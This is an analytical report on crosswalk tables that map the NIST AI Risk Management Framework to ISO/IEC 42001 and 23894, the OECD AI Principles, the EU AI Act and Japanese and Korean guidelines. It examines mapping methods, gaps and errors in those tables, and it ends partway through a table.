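# Crosswalks between the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, the OECD AI Principles, the EU AI Act and Japan's AI guidelines

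## What a crosswalk is and which documents are compared

A crosswalk is a table that pairs elements of one framework, standard or law with related elements of another. Several bodies have issued overlapping rules and advice on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and organisations that build or use AI turn to crosswalks to avoid starting from scratch with each new document. Many of these crosswalks compare another document with the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

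Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, pairs each of the NIST framework's 72 numbered outcomes with "controls", meaning specific safeguards or procedures, from Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework. For example, Saxton paraphrases the first outcome, GOVERN 1.1, as "Understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI" and pairs it with two controls, grading RSK-04 as "direct" and STR-05 as "partial".

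Saxton claims that an organisation with RSK-04 fully in place achieves GOVERN 1.1, and that STR-05 alone achieves it only partly. The reverse does not follow, because an organisation could achieve GOVERN 1.1 without adopting RSK-04. The pairing also does not imply that the organisation obeys any particular law, because GOVERN 1.1 concerns only whether it knows, manages and documents its legal requirements. The grades are one person's judgement. Saxton drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November 2026, reviewed it the next day, and graded 47 outcomes as directly met and 25 as partly met.

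### The documents

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and is meant for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The first of its two parts lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: safe; valid and reliable; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; fair, with harmful bias managed; and privacy-enhanced.

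The second part, the "Core", has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers the context of an AI system and the risks that arise in it, Measure covers how those risks are assessed and tracked, and Manage covers decisions about what to do with them. Govern applies throughout an organisation's risk work, while the other three can be applied to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. The functions have 72 subcategories in total: 19 for Govern, 18 for Map, 22 for Measure and 13 for Manage. Each subcategory describes an outcome but doesn't prescribe a method. NIST does not set a pass mark or issue certificates.

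The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. No law requires organisations in general to adopt it, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, and a customer can make that certificate a condition of a contract.

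ISO/IEC 23894, which the same two bodies published in February 2023, gives guidance on a process for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks from AI. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. Organisations cannot be certified against it, because guidance contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are a recommendation to governments and are not legally binding. Five state general values for trustworthy AI, and the other five concern national policy.

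The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only binding law in the group. It applies to AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into use there. Its main technical and procedural duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

Two Japanese ministries first issued the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines combine general principles with practical advice for companies that develop, supply or use AI.

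These differences in subject limit what any crosswalk table can establish. A company can run an excellent management system and still sell a product that breaks the AI Act, because management-system auditors examine the company, while regulators enforcing the Act examine the product. A principle such as fairness contains no steps, so a row that pairs it with a risk-management procedure matches an aim with one possible way to achieve it.

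### Kinds of mapping

NIST has a method for recording such relationships, but it was written for cybersecurity and privacy documents, not for the AI RMF. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, observe that many existing mappings leave out how two items are related. Such a mapping saves users a little time, but they must still read both documents to learn what the pairing means.

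The simplest of these mapping styles is the *concept crosswalk*, which records only that a relationship exists between two items. (Writers on AI policy use "crosswalk" more loosely, for any table of correspondences, as this report does.) A *set-theory mapping* records which of five relationships holds between items A and B: A is equal to B, is a subset of B (B contains everything in A and more), is a superset of B, intersects with B (each has something that the other lacks), or has no relationship to B.

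Suppose rule A in one document reads "Keep a register of all AI systems in use" and rule B in another reads "Keep a register of AI systems used in hiring". A concept crosswalk contains only the entry "A – B". A set-theory mapping contains the entry "A is a superset of B", so a reader can tell that a firm that follows A already meets B, while a firm that follows only B has more to do to meet A. If rule B also included the words "and review it every year", the concept crosswalk entry would stay the same, but the set-theory entry would change to "intersects with", because following A would no longer satisfy B.

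A set-theory mapping also needs a stated basis for comparison, which Scarfone and colleagues call the rationale. It can be syntactic (similarity of wording), semantic (similarity of meaning) or functional (similarity of the results of carrying the items out). The choice of rationale can change which relationship is recorded. For example, two of NIST's older frameworks, one on cybersecurity and one on privacy, have nearly identical sentences requiring organisations to manage identities and credentials. One sentence has "users" where the other has "individuals", and the order of the last few words differs. The two sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their documents. NIST's published mapping records them as semantically equal.

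A third style, the *supportive mapping*, describes how one item helps to achieve another. The supporting item can be one example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that must come first. The style also has a label for items that contradict each other, a relationship that a concept crosswalk cannot show. Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the labels, but an expert has to reread both texts to add labels to a concept crosswalk.

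An empty cell in a crosswalk may reflect a real gap between two documents, or only a mapper's decision to leave out a weak link. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and, in most cases, not to aim for completeness, because a table full of tenuous links loses its value.

### Three senses of "corresponds"

A statement that an item in the AI RMF "corresponds to" an item in another document can mean three distinct things, and the evidence for each is different.

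*Shared words* means that both texts use the same or similar terms. This is easy to check but is weak evidence that the texts agree, because one can use "transparent" to mean telling people that they are dealing with a machine while the other uses it to mean keeping records for an inspector. Some wording is also shared because one text took it from another. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and an ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, so agreement on that definition does not show that separate groups of experts reached the same view.

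*Matching process steps* means that an organisation that carries out one item does much or all of the work the other requires. This is close to what Scarfone and colleagues call a functional comparison. To check for a match, a reader has to compare who must act, what they must act on, when they must do it, and what record they must have at the end.

*Legal conformity* means that following one document counts in law as meeting a duty under another. NIST's method has no category for this. Legal conformity exists only where a law provides for it, however similar the two texts are. EU law does so for certain European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal.

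A firm that mistakes the first sense for the second may skip work it still has to do. Mistaking the second for the third is more serious, since the firm may sell a system believing it has met its legal duties by following a voluntary framework.

### NIST's public list

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public list of tables that connect the AI RMF, or in one case its generative AI supplement, to other documents. It had twelve entries, most of them from outside NIST.

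| Document paired with the AI RMF | Date given | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised table) | August 2025 | INCITS/AI, a US standards committee |
| ISO/IEC 42005, on AI impact assessment | August 2025 | INCITS/AI |
| Singapore's AI Verify testing framework (paired with the generative AI supplement) | May 2025 | IMDA, a Singaporean regulator |
| Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | December 2024 | TTA, a Korean standards body |
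| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (two tables) | April and September 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, on AI life cycles and applications | April 2024 | INCITS |
| A taxonomy of trustworthiness for AI | December 2023 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley |
| Singapore's AI Verify | October 2023 | NIST |
| BSA framework to build trust in AI | April 2023 | BSA, a software trade group |
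| OECD recommendation, proposed EU AI Act and two US policy documents | January 2023 | NIST |
| ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (superseded table) | January 2023 | NIST |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | none | Microsoft |

Microsoft supplied the ISO/IEC 42001 table, though people often describe it as NIST's own. An older NIST page may have encouraged the mistake by introducing the collection with the words "NIST has prepared several crosswalks" (NIST, 2023). Microsoft sells AI services to customers who may follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, so it has some interest in a close match between the two. That interest is a reason to check the table, but it isn't evidence of an error.

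NIST lists a table only if it maps elements of the AI RMF to a resource that anyone can use online for free, reflects the contents of the AI RMF accurately, and does not advertise a product or service. NIST staff review submissions against these conditions before posting them. The accuracy condition covers only the AI RMF, so contributors do not have to show that they have read the other document correctly. They also do not have to label the type of relationship or explain what the table is for. NIST warns that a listing does not imply endorsement of the other resource, or that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

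The ISO entries do not clearly meet the condition on free access. The AI RMF is free to download, but ISO sells its standards, including 42001 and 23894. A reader who has not bought the ISO standard can check a row's description of the AI RMF but not its description of the standard. NIST does not explain on the page how these entries qualify.

### The revision of the AI RMF

Every table on the list relates to version 1.0 of the framework or its supplement. NIST is revising that version, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. As of 6 December 2026 it had published no replacement, although some websites already refer to an "AI RMF 2.0". The newest related document on the page is a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile is a supplement that adapts the framework to one area.

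Part of the revision follows from the White House's instruction to NIST, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The White House named these subjects but not the subcategories to change, so the likely effect on the 72 outcomes has to be inferred from the wording of version 1.0.

Diversity is the clearest case. The category GOVERN 3 opens with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and its first subcategory, GOVERN 3.1, describes risk decisions informed by a diverse team. MAP 1.2 includes demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The nearest match for climate change is MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models, though it does not use the phrase "climate change". None of the 72 subcategories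 mentions misinformation, which NIST covers mainly in its July 2024 supplement on generative AI. MEASURE 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, is harder to classify because it concerns the behaviour of AI systems, not the make-up of a workforce. NIST could keep it while removing the language on diversity. If NIST deletes or renumbers subcategories, the matching rows in existing crosswalks will point to text that is no longer there.

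The vocabulary may also change. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in their non-statutory documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term and does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on several departments' websites. NIST renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still refers to the "AI Risk Management Framework" by its old title. New drafts follow the order, and in a bulletin of 9 November NIST (2026) invited comments on a report about attacks on "SI systems". If the revised framework also uses the new term, its central term will differ from the one in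 the ISO standards, the OECD principles, the EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines, even though they describe the same technology.

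## Shared words: the OECD principles, the proposed EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines

NIST's January 2023 *Crosswalk* is the plainest example of matching by words. It has one row for each of the AI RMF's seven trustworthiness characteristics, and each row lists related terms from four other documents: the OECD recommendation that contains the AI Principles, the EU AI Act as then proposed, a 2020 executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It gives no article numbers and does not label the type of relationship. Four of the rows follow, without the two US documents.

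| AI RMF characteristic | OECD recommendation (2019) | Proposed EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Robustness; "AI system lifecycle phases involve verification and validation" | Robustness; validation; accuracy |
| Secure and resilient | Security | Security; cybersecurity |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency and responsible disclosure; accountability | Transparency; accountability |
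| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-centred values and fairness | Non-discrimination |

In the first row, the OECD phrase about validation comes from a definition of the stages in a system's life. Validation there is something developers do at one stage, while "valid" in the AI RMF describes a quality of the system. The two are related, but a system can go through validation and fail.

The fairness row pairs the AI RMF's "fairness", which includes concerns for equality and equity, with the narrower EU term "non-discrimination". EU law mostly protects people from discrimination on listed grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. A speech recogniser that works badly for people with a rural accent has a fairness problem under the AI RMF but may still be lawful in the EU, because a regional accent is not usually one of those grounds.

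A footnote in Japan's current guidelines, the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) from the communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI), compares several official meanings of transparency. NIST separates transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision, and what the result means to the user). Transparency in the AI Act includes explainability, along with traceability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A company that used NIST's row to find everything the Act means by "transparency" would therefore miss part of it.

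### Subjects without a row

Every row starts from an AI RMF term, so a subject in another document appears only if it resembles one of the seven characteristics. The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has no row. Neither does the AI Act's duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which was in the proposal and is in the final law.

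The AI RMF does cover human oversight, though the table omits it. MAP 3.5 deals with processes for oversight, and GOVERN 3.2 with who is responsible for it. NIST and Singapore's regulator IMDA also made a crosswalk between the framework and AI Verify, published that October (NIST, 2023). Its rows come from the framework's Core, which groups 72 subcategories into 19 categories. AI Verify's principle of "human agency and oversight" appears beside 13 of those categories. So human oversight is missing from the January table because NIST chose to compare only the seven characteristics.

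The "growth" part of the OECD principle on inclusive growth has no close counterpart in the AI RMF. AI Verify has a principle called "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being", and the Singapore crosswalk places it beside eight of the AI RMF's 19 categories, always through the same item, 11.1. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the principle as ensuring good outcomes for people and the planet. The AI RMF has matching outcomes on social and environmental effects, but none of its subcategories specifically concerns sharing the economic gains from AI.

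### Changes to the OECD and EU texts

NIST marked the table "Draft for Comment", and its public list has no final version. The OECD and the EU have changed their texts since then.

The OECD's 2024 revision replaced the title "human-centred values and fairness" with one about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy", so the title in NIST's fairness row is out of date. The OECD also reworded the life-cycle definition behind the first row, and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It changed the 2019 text's example of a safeguard from "human determination" to "human agency and oversight".

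EU legislators kept the human oversight duty from the Commission's 2021 proposal in the final AI Act. They added specific rules for general-purpose AI models and replaced the proposal's definition of an AI system with one close to the OECD's. A new table of shared words would therefore show more overlap between the OECD and EU texts than the 2023 table does, and there would be good reason to include a row on human oversight.

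### The Japan–US table of definitions

NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published two crosswalks in 2024 to confirm how the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business relate to each other (AISI Japan, 2024). The April table, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, gives full definitions, so readers can compare meanings as well as words.

The accuracy entries differ in meaning, though they look alike. The AI RMF uses an international standard's definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. In the Japanese guidelines, accuracy means that the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements". If a hospital requires a scan-reading system to classify 90% of cases correctly, systems that score 91% and 97% both satisfy the Japanese definition, but the second is more accurate under the AI RMF's definition.

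The Japanese guidelines do not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and do not clearly mention resilience. However, privacy protection is one of their ten guiding principles, and their section on transparency includes advice on improving explainability and interpretability.

The April table also avoids the main fault of NIST's 2023 table, because it ends with a section for Japanese terms that the AI RMF does not define: "human-centric", "education/literacy", "ensuring fair competition" and "innovation". That section could also have included accountability, which has a Japanese definition in the table but a blank on the AI RMF side. "Human-centric" is the broadest of the four terms. It requires businesses at least to respect constitutional and internationally recognised human rights, and in the table's notes it complements both safety and privacy.

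MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) lists the AI RMF and the OECD recommendation among the sources for the ten principles in Japan's current guidelines. The guidelines overlap with the AI RMF partly because Japanese officials consulted it.

### The Japan–US table of topics

The September table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares 39 topics from NIST's Playbook, a collection of suggested actions for carrying out the AI RMF. This comparison is therefore again organized around the American framework. No row cites the main-text principles on fair competition or innovation.

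The table lists differences on six topics: adversarial attacks, deployment, decommissioning, diversity, drift and pre-trained models. The difference is clearest for decommissioning, where the AI RMF emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to tell stakeholders after a service ends. A company that closed a chatbot could follow the Japanese advice by notifying every customer, yet leave the underlying model connected to its customer database.

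Both documents call for monitoring after a system is deployed, but the Japanese guidelines also suggest incentives for reporting problems.

The two documents may differ less on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail, than the table suggests. According to the table, both recognise the risk, and the AI RMF also emphasises red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But MIC's marked-up copy of the guidelines shows that version 1.1 recommended red teaming in its section on advanced AI systems, which the table's row on adversarial attacks does not cite.

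The other 33 topics are marked "No differences noted". They include "Explainability and Interpretability", "Privacy" and "Secure and Resilient", even though, according to the April table, there was no Japanese definition of explainability, interpretability or privacy and no clear mention of resilience. According to a footnote, the phrase means that the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference, and "it does not imply that no differences are present".

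The two tables are compatible on explainability and privacy, because the AI RMF and the Japanese guidelines can both give advice on a subject that only one of them defines. Only the April table shows that the AI RMF distinguishes explainability from interpretability and that the Japanese guidelines define neither.

Resilience is harder to reconcile. In the AI RMF, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events or degrade safely. The only main-text reference in the "Secure and Resilient" row is to Japan's eighth principle, which covers education and literacy, although security is the fifth. The current English text of the eighth principle recommends education that will "enhance the resilience against risks", meaning the resilience of people, not AI systems. The reviewers may have matched the word alone or entered the wrong number. The row also cites appendix passages on security, which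 support the security half, but the main-text reference is weak evidence of agreement on resilient systems.

### Japan's guidelines since the crosswalks

The September table links to the announcement of version 1.0, METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The ministries issued version 1.01 in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. NIST lists no crosswalk to these later versions.

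Some differences in the 2024 tables have since narrowed. According to the April table, the Japanese guidelines have no categories of bias, while NIST has three: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和６年度更新内容* (2025) records that the ministries added a definition of bias in version 1.1. The current guidelines also describe NIST's three categories in a footnote.

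Version 1.2 also covers subjects that have no row in the September table. It defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal, and "physical AI" as a system that uses sensors and acts on its surroundings without human intervention. MIC and METI's summary of the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), lists new advice on limiting agents' permissions and keeping people involved in decisions. None of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories mentions AI agents.

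Two smaller changes affect existing rows. The ministries now warn developers that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing plausible reasons, not describing its internal logic. This makes the guidance on explainability more specific than the text the reviewers compared. The ministries also moved discriminatory output from technical risks to ethical and legal ones, reasoning that technical properties alone cannot determine whether an output is discriminatory.

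Thirteen of the 39 rows cite Part 2.D, which in version 1.0 covered businesses involved in advanced AI systems. In version 1.2 the ministries replaced its detailed instructions with the guiding principles for all AI actors from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The first eleven principles keep their numbers, so a reader who follows an old reference will find the right subject but less detail.

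### Other government efforts at common terms

The United States and the EU tried to agree on vocabulary directly. In December 2022, their Trade and Technology Council published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, which set out plans for shared terminology, cooperation on standards and joint tracking of risks. A first glossary of 65 terms followed in May 2023, and a second edition in April 2024. Unlike NIST's 2023 table, the glossary records agreed meanings for words that both sides use, but it cannot change the definitions in the AI Act. The council held its last ministerial meeting under the Biden administration in April 2024, and no third edition of the glossary had appeared when that administration left office.

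FPF reports that IMDA and NIST created Singapore's crosswalk to reduce the cost to companies of meeting several sets of requirements. They matched AI Verify's process checks to the AI RMF's categories but left out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no testing software to compare them with.

The table does not support FPF's description of it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. For example, the row for GOVERN 4, on a culture of considering and communicating risk, lists all of AI Verify's sections on safety and fairness. FPF says this means that all the checks in those sections are relevant to the outcome, but a company cannot tell from this which checks would be enough.

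The Singapore work continued with the generative AI crosswalk from NIST (2025), although AI Verify was not originally suited to that technology.

South Korea's crosswalk comes closest to solving the problem of direction, because it has one table that starts from a Korean guidebook and another that starts from the AI RMF. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) wrote both the guidebook and the crosswalk, which NIST published in December 2024 (NIST, 2024). The guidebook consists of questions for developers. For example, the crosswalk pairs "Have you formed an AI governance group?" with GOVERN 1.2 and 1.5. TTA was already interested in compatibility in 2022, when it commented on the AI RMF's second draft and told NIST that matching its own work to international discussions would take a lot of effort.

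Some links appear in only one of the two Korean tables. According to a note, the guidebook item in such a link is a subset of a broader AI RMF subcategory, so a company that completes the Korean item covers only part of the American outcome. The January 2023 table does not indicate partial coverage like this.

NIST's list has no revision of the Korean crosswalk, but TTA still certifies AI systems and the organisations behind them. In May 2026 it gave its first AI governance certificate to the Gyeonggi provincial government, Digital Today reported. TTA based its criteria for that review on an ISO/IEC standard on the governance of AI, not on the AI RMF.

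## Matching process steps: ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, like the four functions of the AI RMF, describe what an organisation should do about AI, so crosswalks to them can compare activities as well as terms. The main crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 has one row for each function, while the main crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is much more detailed, with one row for each of the 72 subcategories.

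### ISO/IEC 23894, function by function

The INCITS/AI committee supplied NIST with a revised crosswalk, which replaced NIST's 2023 draft for comment, *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894*.

| AI RMF function | ISO/IEC 23894 clauses in the revised table | New since the 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 5.2 to 5.4 (leadership, integration, design), 5.6 (evaluation), 6.1 (general) | 5.6, 6.1 |
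| Map | 5.4.1 (the organisation's context), 6.3.2 to 6.3.4 (scope, context, risk criteria), parts of 6.4 (risk assessment), 6.7 (recording and reporting) | 6.4.2.2 (assets and their value) |
| Measure | 5.7 (improvement), 6.3.4, parts of 6.4, 6.6 (monitoring and review), 6.7 | 6.4.4 (risk evaluation) |
| Manage | 5.5 (implementation), 5.6, 5.7, 6.5 (risk treatment), 6.6, 6.7 | 5.6 |

The most important addition is clause 6.4.4, risk evaluation, in which an organisation compares the risks it has analysed with its own criteria and decides which need action. The 2023 draft gave no counterpart for this clause, although MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerances and MANAGE 1.2 covers the priority of treatments.

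The revision also removed useful markings on clauses that refer to ISO 31000, the general risk standard. NIST had marked eight of these in the 2023 draft, including those on roles, resources and monitoring. The revised table has only a general note about the relationship between the two ISO standards, so readers can no longer see which matches concern ordinary risk management.

Several clauses appear under more than one function. For example, recording and reporting is a single step in ISO/IEC 23894, but the committee placed it under Map, Measure and Manage because the AI RMF calls for documentation in all three.

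A note under the revised table lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. The 2023 draft omits the clause without comment. Yet the table pairs Govern with clause 5.4.5, "Establishing communication and consultation", which is in the part of the standard on setting up a risk management framework, whereas clause 6.2 is in the part on the risk process itself. The OECD's Policy Navigator, an online database, includes "communicating and consulting" in its summary of that process. The committee may have concluded that the AI RMF covers setting up arrangements for consultation but not carrying it out.

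The subcategories make that conclusion hard to defend. GOVERN 5.1 covers collecting and using feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. MAP 5.2 covers regular engagement with the people and organisations that have a role in the system's life. MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes. A table with a row for each subcategory would have offered at least these three candidates for clause 6.2. The committee's table has only a one-line summary of each function, and none of the four summaries mentions consultation, so the gap probably exists because each row covers a whole function.

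Large rows can also hide gaps. The Measure row covers 22 subcategories, including MEASURE 2.2 on protecting people who take part in evaluations and MEASURE 2.12 on environmental impact. The row lists clauses on risk criteria, analysis and monitoring, but a company cannot tell from them whether ISO/IEC 23894 would help with either subject.

The note on unmatched clauses is incomplete too. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) includes clause 4, on the principles of AI risk management, which the committee neither matched nor listed as unmatched. The committee also left out the annexes on AI-related objectives and sources of risk.

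Gap counts depend heavily on what the mapper accepts as a match. TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a vendor's automated comparison, reports both one gap and 22 gaps on the same page. Of the 33 items compared, 11 have direct matches. The total of 22 includes all the others, while the total of one apparently includes only the item with no match of any kind.

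### ISO/IEC 42001, subcategory by subcategory

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 and in Annex A. The clauses cover the management system as a whole, including leadership, planning and internal audit. Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control and uses the same numbering, so B.8.4 explains control A.8.4.

In the table that NIST lists, Microsoft gave each of the 72 subcategories at least one ISO entry and used all 38 items of guidance in Annex B. Because Microsoft did not grade the matches, near-equivalents look the same as faint resemblances, and the table cannot show gaps. The number of entries does not indicate how close a match is either. GOVERN 2.2, on training, has one entry and is among the closest matches, while MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, has seven entries, none of which mentions security in its title.

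GOVERN 2.2 describes staff and partners who receive training in AI risk management. Microsoft paired it with clause 7.2, "Competence". According to ISO/IEC (2023), the standard shares clause titles and core text with ISO's other management-system standards. That shared text requires an organisation to decide what competence the people working under its control need, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. The two items match closely because they cover largely the same people and activity, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. A company can satisfy clause 7.2 without training anyone if it hires only experienced specialists, and it can achieve GOVERN 2.2 but fail clause 7.2 if it trains everyone and keeps no evidence of their competence.

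MANAGE 2.4 describes mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, for overriding or switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. Microsoft's crosswalk matches it only loosely, with four entries covering guidance on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. Each could help. For instance, an operator needs to know the intended use to recognise when a system departs from it. But a company could write all the documents and still have no means of switching the system off, and nobody with the authority to do so. Microsoft left out B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, although it used that item for two other subcategories that involve taking systems out of service (GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 4.1).

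The match for MANAGE 4.3 is doubtful. MANAGE 4.3 covers telling the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and having processes to track and recover from them. The obvious ISO counterpart is B.8.4, "Communication of incidents", but Microsoft instead listed management review inputs, information for interested parties, and operation and monitoring. B.8.4 appears under MEASURE 2.1, which concerns documenting test sets, metrics and testing tools. It also appears in two more suitable rows, GOVERN 4.3 on identifying incidents and sharing information, and MEASURE 3.3 on feedback from users. A company that planned its incident notices from the MANAGE 4.3 row alone would miss the ISO control written for that purpose.

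### Errors and sources in the ISO/IEC 42001 table

Three entries have the wrong title for their number, as a comparison with the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) shows.

| AI RMF row | Entry in the crosswalk | Correct title for that number |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2, roles in human oversight | B.3.2 "Management review inputs" | AI roles and responsibilities |
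| MAP 1.4, business value | B.2.2 "Customers" | AI policy |
| MAP 1.5, risk tolerances | 6.1.1 "Objective" | General |

In the GOVERN 3.2 row, the number is probably right and the title wrong, since B.3.2 deals with roles. The MAP 1.4 row is harder to correct. "Customers" is the title of B.10.4, but guidance on either customers or AI policy could plausibly be relevant to a system's business value, so only Microsoft can say which it meant. There are also smaller errors, such as a duplicate item under MANAGE 1.1.

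Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, on which ISO's members voted between October and December 2023. This probably matters little, because the titles of clauses 4 to 10 are the same in the draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) and the published edition, and ISO normally makes only editorial corrections after that vote.

The reliance on Annex B matters more. Microsoft cited only Annex B in 34 of the 72 rows. ISO labels Annex B "normative", but it contains guidance, and the controls are in Annex A. A company may exclude an Annex A control if it justifies the decision. Certification therefore doesn't show that a company has done everything in those 34 rows, even if every match is sound.

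Five ISO/IEC 42001 clauses are missing from the table: 4.2 on the needs and expectations of interested parties, 6.3 on planning changes, 7.5.1 and 7.5.2 on documents, and 8.1 on operational planning. Someone using the table to go from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI RMF could conclude that these clauses have no counterpart. Clause 4.2 probably does have one, because GOVERN 5 covers engagement with people outside the development team.

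### What the two documents share

Despite these faults, the table supports a substantial overlap in four areas.

Clause 6.1.2 and MAP 5.1 both require an organisation to assess how likely and how serious a system's effects are. Clause 5.3 and GOVERN 2.1 both require clear roles and responsibilities. MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring systems in production, which fits well with clause 9.1 and the guidance on operation, monitoring and event logs.

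The fourth area is supplier control. GOVERN 6.1 and MANAGE 3.1 deal with third-party risks, and Microsoft paired both with B.10.2, on allocating responsibilities, and B.10.3, on suppliers. B.10.2 and B.10.3 give weaker support for GOVERN 6.2, which covers contingency plans for failures in a third party's high-risk data or systems. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, summarises this part of the standard as dividing responsibilities and checking that suppliers' systems fit the organisation's approach to AI. A company can do both without having a plan for when a supplier's model stops working.

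IAPP also calls the standard "light on detail". The AI RMF leaves methods open as well, so two companies can meet the same pair of closely matched steps in quite different ways. For example, one could monitor a loan-scoring system through monthly accuracy tests and the other through customer complaints.

### A crosswalk with visible gaps

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005*, another INCITS/AI table, covers the international guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. It has a row for each of the AI RMF's 19 categories, and eight of the rows are blank.

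All four Manage rows are blank. This makes sense, because an impact assessment identifies possible harms and benefits, while Manage concerns what an organisation does about them. Three rows about third parties are blank (GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3), which suggests that a company needs other guidance on the models and data it buys. The other two blank rows are GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and MEASURE 1, on choosing methods and metrics.

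These blanks are more useful to a planner than the full columns of the ISO/IEC 42001 table. They still need checking against the current standard, because the committee worked from a draft and ISO published the final text in May 2025.

### The OECD's comparison of risk processes

The OECD instead started from a common process and looked for its steps in each framework. Its *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (November 2023) concluded that all the frameworks it examined follow a similar and "sometimes functionally equivalent" process.

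The glossary of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) matches terms across the frameworks. The OECD's step of defining a system's scope and context corresponds to "Map" in the AI RMF and "scoping" in ISO 31000. The OECD's "assess" corresponds to "Measure" in the AI RMF, and its "treat" to "Manage".

The glossary also records a difference in what organisations assess. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies treat risk as possible harm to people, the environment and society, including harm linked to a company's business partners. The AI RMF and ISO 31000 treat effects as positive or negative, and an assessment under them can concern risks to the company itself. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, one assessment could focus on losses from borrowers who default and another on applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. Both would count as the same process step,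 but the bank would learn about different risks.

For each of six steps in responsible business conduct, the OECD also lists related provisions in other frameworks. It warns that the result is "not an equivalency framework".

| OECD step | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
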